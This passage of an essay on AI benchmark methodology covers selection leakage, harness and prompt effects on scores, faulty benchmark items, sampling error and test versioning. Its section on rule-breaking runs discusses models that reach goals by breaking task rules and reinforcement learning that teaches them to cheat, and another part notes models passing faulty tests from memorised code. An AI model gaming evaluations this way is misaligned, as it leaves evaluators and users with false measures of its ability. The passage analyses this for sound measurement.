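IRM leads by 11.7 points under the last rule and trails by 0.2 under the first. A researcher who reported only the last row could present IRM as a major advance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it includes a selection rule, and that researchers should clearly label any result that depended on looking at the test group.

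The same applies to reinforcement-learning fine-tuning. The small search agent's scores were somewhat too high because the researchers chose each checkpoint using the same questions on which they reported results. The usual solution is to train on one set of questions, choose checkpoints and settings on a second, and test once on a third. To claim that a model can handle an unfamiliar kind of question, the developer must keep that kind out of both the training and selection sets. If the developer claims only that the model does well on that kind of question, they can use a separate sample of it for selection.

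### Matching the intended use

A criterion can be fair to every model and still measure something users don't need. An average over all difficulty levels is of little use to someone who has only hard problems, and pass@32 is of little use to someone who gets only one answer.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes a similar complaint about ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules by playing. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tests models with a deliberately generic harness (the software that connects a model to its task). OpenAI points out that this harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarise long histories. With those two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's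 score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but the argument is sound for anyone deciding whether to use the model in OpenAI's products, because the second score comes from conditions closer to theirs. The argument is weaker for comparing models from different companies. If each company supplied its own harness, a better harness could be mistaken for a better model.

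### Sound questions with room for improvement

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads the description of a bug and writes a fix, which has to pass tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which an earlier OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems. Some tests were too narrow, such as one that would reject many correct fixes because it required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. Others were too wide, such as a set of tests that covered three bugs when the description covered only one.

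The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, all of which models had difficulty solving. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could legitimately solve those 82, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the real room for improvement may have been under 3 points instead of 19.

A model could also pass faulty tests by reproducing memorised original code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning referred to a parameter that the tests required but the description did not. OpenAI probed three models, each from a different company, and all of them could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. A higher score might therefore reflect more memorisation of the original code, and OpenAI has stopped reporting the benchmark.

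FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, had even more faulty items. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed after human review, together 42% of the original 350.

The errors in FrontierMath seem to have affected models more evenly than the faults in SWE-bench Verified. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news aggregator's summary of Epoch's posts, the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. A wrong reference answer usually lowers every capable model's score by the same amount, so it distorts the scores more than the rankings. The faults in SWE-bench Verified are worse for comparisons because a model that has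 seen the original code can work around them, which gives it an advantage over an equally skilled model that hasn't.

### The surrounding software

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning and compresses long histories.

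| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but the harness changes the score by more than 35 points at every level. With the Standard harness, the six scores span 45 points. With the Provider Adapter, they span only about 3 points and leave little headroom, so the test could hardly detect an improvement.

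A fixed criterion can use either harness, but it is a mistake to compare a score from one with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison that TNW had also printed. It set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so Astra's lead on that harness is about 55 points, not 92. ARC Prize now reports labelled results from both harnesses.

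Changing the prompt can raise a model's score more than training does. Before comparing rewards for their small search agent, Jayadas and colleagues found that a shorter prompt raised the untrained model's exact-match score 6.6-fold, and a second round of changes raised it roughly another 1.7-fold. Together, these changes produced about an 11-fold increase, while the best training run produced a 3.8-fold increase. The team settled on one prompt before training with any of the rewards, and used the same code to write the prompts in training and testing. If each reward had come with its own prompt, it would have been almost impossible to separate the effects of the rewards from those of the prompts.

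A benchmark's software can also change while its name stays the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes a significant upgrade to its testing software in February 2026. Scores from before and after the upgrade are comparable only if Epoch retested the older models.

### Runs that break the rules

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model broke the rules.

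An evaluator can count runs that reach the goal by breaking the rules as failures, leave them out, or count them as successes. Suppose that in 100 attempts a model succeeds within the rules 45 times, reaches the goal by breaking them 20 times, and fails 35 times. Its success rate is 45% under the first method, 56% under the second and 65% under the third. The differences can be much larger when the result is reported as a time horizon in hours, which is the task length at which a fitted success curve crosses 50%. If success falls slowly as tasks get longer, a small upward shift of the curve moves the crossing point a long way.

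Counting runs in which the model breaks the rules as failures suits an employer who would reject the work, while counting them as successes may suit someone who wants to know what the model could achieve if nobody enforced the rules. Leaving them out is hardest to defend, because a model may break the rules mostly on tasks it can't solve honestly, and the remaining tasks would then be easier than the full set.

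Whether to count rule-breaking successes as passes matters especially after reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to cheat. If training turns ten in every hundred attempts from honest failures into rule-breaking successes, the model's score rises by 10 points if those successes count as passes and doesn't change if they count as failures. The evaluator should decide how to count them before testing and report the share of rule-breaking runs separately.

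### Errors smaller than the claimed difference

If a model answers each of $m$ questions once and its accuracy is $\rho$, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)/m}$. If two models answer different questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.4 times as large. It is usually smaller when they answer the same questions, because only the questions that exactly one model gets right affect the difference. If these are a fraction $q$ of the test and the models are about equally accurate, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{q/m}$.

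The table assumes an accuracy of 50% and, in the last column, $q = 0.2$. All figures are in percentage points.

| Questions | Standard error of one score | 95% margin for a difference, separate questions | 95% margin for a difference, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | 25 | 16 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

A lead of 10 percentage points on a 30-question mathematics contest could easily be luck, and a lead of 1 point is uncertain even with 5,000 questions. Blum and Hardt compared the top submission on a competition's public leaderboard with each of the next nine, using 8,400 private questions. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, only the submissions ranked eighth and ninth differed clearly from the first.

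Sampling more answers to the same questions doesn't remove the error that comes from the choice of questions. Chen and colleagues report a 95% interval of ±0.39 points for their trained 7B model on MATH, based on ten evaluation runs, but this interval covers only the randomness in the model's answers. Their scores are consistent with a test of 500 questions, and the choice of those questions would add a margin of up to about 4 points.

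Results also vary between training runs. Jayadas and colleagues tested their search agents on 51,713 questions. Because one benchmark with 125 questions counts for a seventh of the average, the standard error is about 0.6 points, not the 0.2 expected from the total. Even 0.6 points is small compared with the 5.2 points between the best and worst seeds trained with exact match. To claim that one reward is better than another, a researcher needs several training runs as well as enough questions.

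### When a fixed test goes out of date

A test can satisfy all seven premises when it is new and fail several of them later. Its questions leak into training data, better models score close to the maximum, and people find errors in it. The test becomes a worse measure unless evaluators revise it, but once they do, they can no longer compare new scores with old ones.

This objection is serious for a chart of progress over several years, but much less so for a single study, where the criterion has to stay fixed only until the researchers have scored all their models.

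For long-term comparisons, evaluators can number each revision. Epoch listed the changes to FrontierMath, kept version 1 available and, according to backlist, tested some earlier models on version 2. Retesting old models is the most reliable way to relate scores on two versions, but it costs money and may be impossible once a company has withdrawn a model.

Rescoring a model's stored outputs takes less compute than running the model again. Suppose an old model scored 40% on version 1 of a test and a new model scores 60% on version 2, which corrected some reference answers but kept the same questions. The evaluator rescores the old model's stored answers under version 2 and gets 52%. Of the apparent 20-point improvement, 12 points come from the revision and 8 from the new model. The evaluator should also score the new model's answers under version 1. If the result is 45%, the new model leads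 under both versions, but by 5 points on version 1 and 8 on version 2.

Rescoring stored outputs works when a revision removes questions, corrects reference answers or changes the extractor. If the harness or the wording of a question changes, stored outputs can't be reused, because the model might have responded differently.

Another remedy is to name one primary measure in advance, along with any secondary ones. Researchers then judge the main claim by the primary measure and use the others to help explain the result. They can also use a revised test as a secondary measure for a while before it replaces the old one. However, adding secondary measures doesn't fix a badly chosen primary one. If a secondary measure exposes a fault in the primary measure, the researchers should report the original result, explain the fault and test the new claim on fresh questions.

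A sealed final test set protects against leakage and adaptive reuse. Nobody sees its questions or any scores on them until the end, as with the private questions that decide the winner of a competition. Each release of scores weakens this protection, so a long-running benchmark needs a supply of new questions.

Outsiders can't check a secret test set for errors. Epoch has published only 12 of the FrontierMath problems, which may help explain why so many faulty ones went unnoticed until its own review. A test set must also be kept from every developer whose models it is used to compare. OpenAI helped to fund FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which Epoch discloses. Even if OpenAI never uses those problems in development, other companies can't easily confirm this.

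### An example: a length-penalised mathematics model

Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model on competition mathematics. Both receive a reward for correct answers, and the second also receives a small penalty for each token. A tutoring service wants to use the second model, and the developer hopes to show that the penalty makes answers much shorter and lowers accuracy by at most 3 points. The criterion is exact match on 500 new problems with one answer each, together with the average number of tokens.

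The developer first uses a separate validation set to check that the criterion is fair to both models. The penalised model might save tokens by omitting the sentence that contains its final answer, so the developer compares how often the extractor finds an answer from each model. A low token limit would create the opposite bias by cutting off the other model's longer solutions, so the developer sets the limit at 16,000 tokens, which almost no answer reaches. The developer also uses the validation set to choose the penalty size and the checkpoints, which leaves the 500 test problems unused.

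Next, the developer matches the test to the service. Students get one answer and the service pays for every token, so pass@1 and answer length are the right measures. The test has the same mix of difficulty as the students' questions. The hardest 100 problems also get a separate score, because a length penalty is most likely to cut useful reasoning there. Two mathematicians check the reference answers. Both models run with the same prompt, temperature and software version.

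The prompt includes an instruction to show the working, but a model trained to be brief may learn to give only a number. Students need the working, so the developer decides in advance to count an answer without it as wrong and to report how often each model gives such an answer.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 problems | 72% | 71% |
| Hardest 100 | 40% | 31% |
| Other 400 | 80% | 81% |
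| Average tokens | 3,000 | 1,400 |

On 75 of the 500 problems, one model is right and the other wrong, so $q = 0.15$ and the 95% margin for the difference is about 3.4 points. The measured loss is 1 point, but the true loss could be as large as 4.4, more than the developer would accept. With 5,000 problems and the same percentages, the largest plausible loss would be about 2.1 points, and the claim would hold for these two models. A claim about the penalty itself would also need several training runs with each reward.

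The 9-point loss on the hardest problems has a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so it could be due to chance. It is still a good reason to collect more hard problems before the service adopts the model, since students with hard problems may need the longer answers most.
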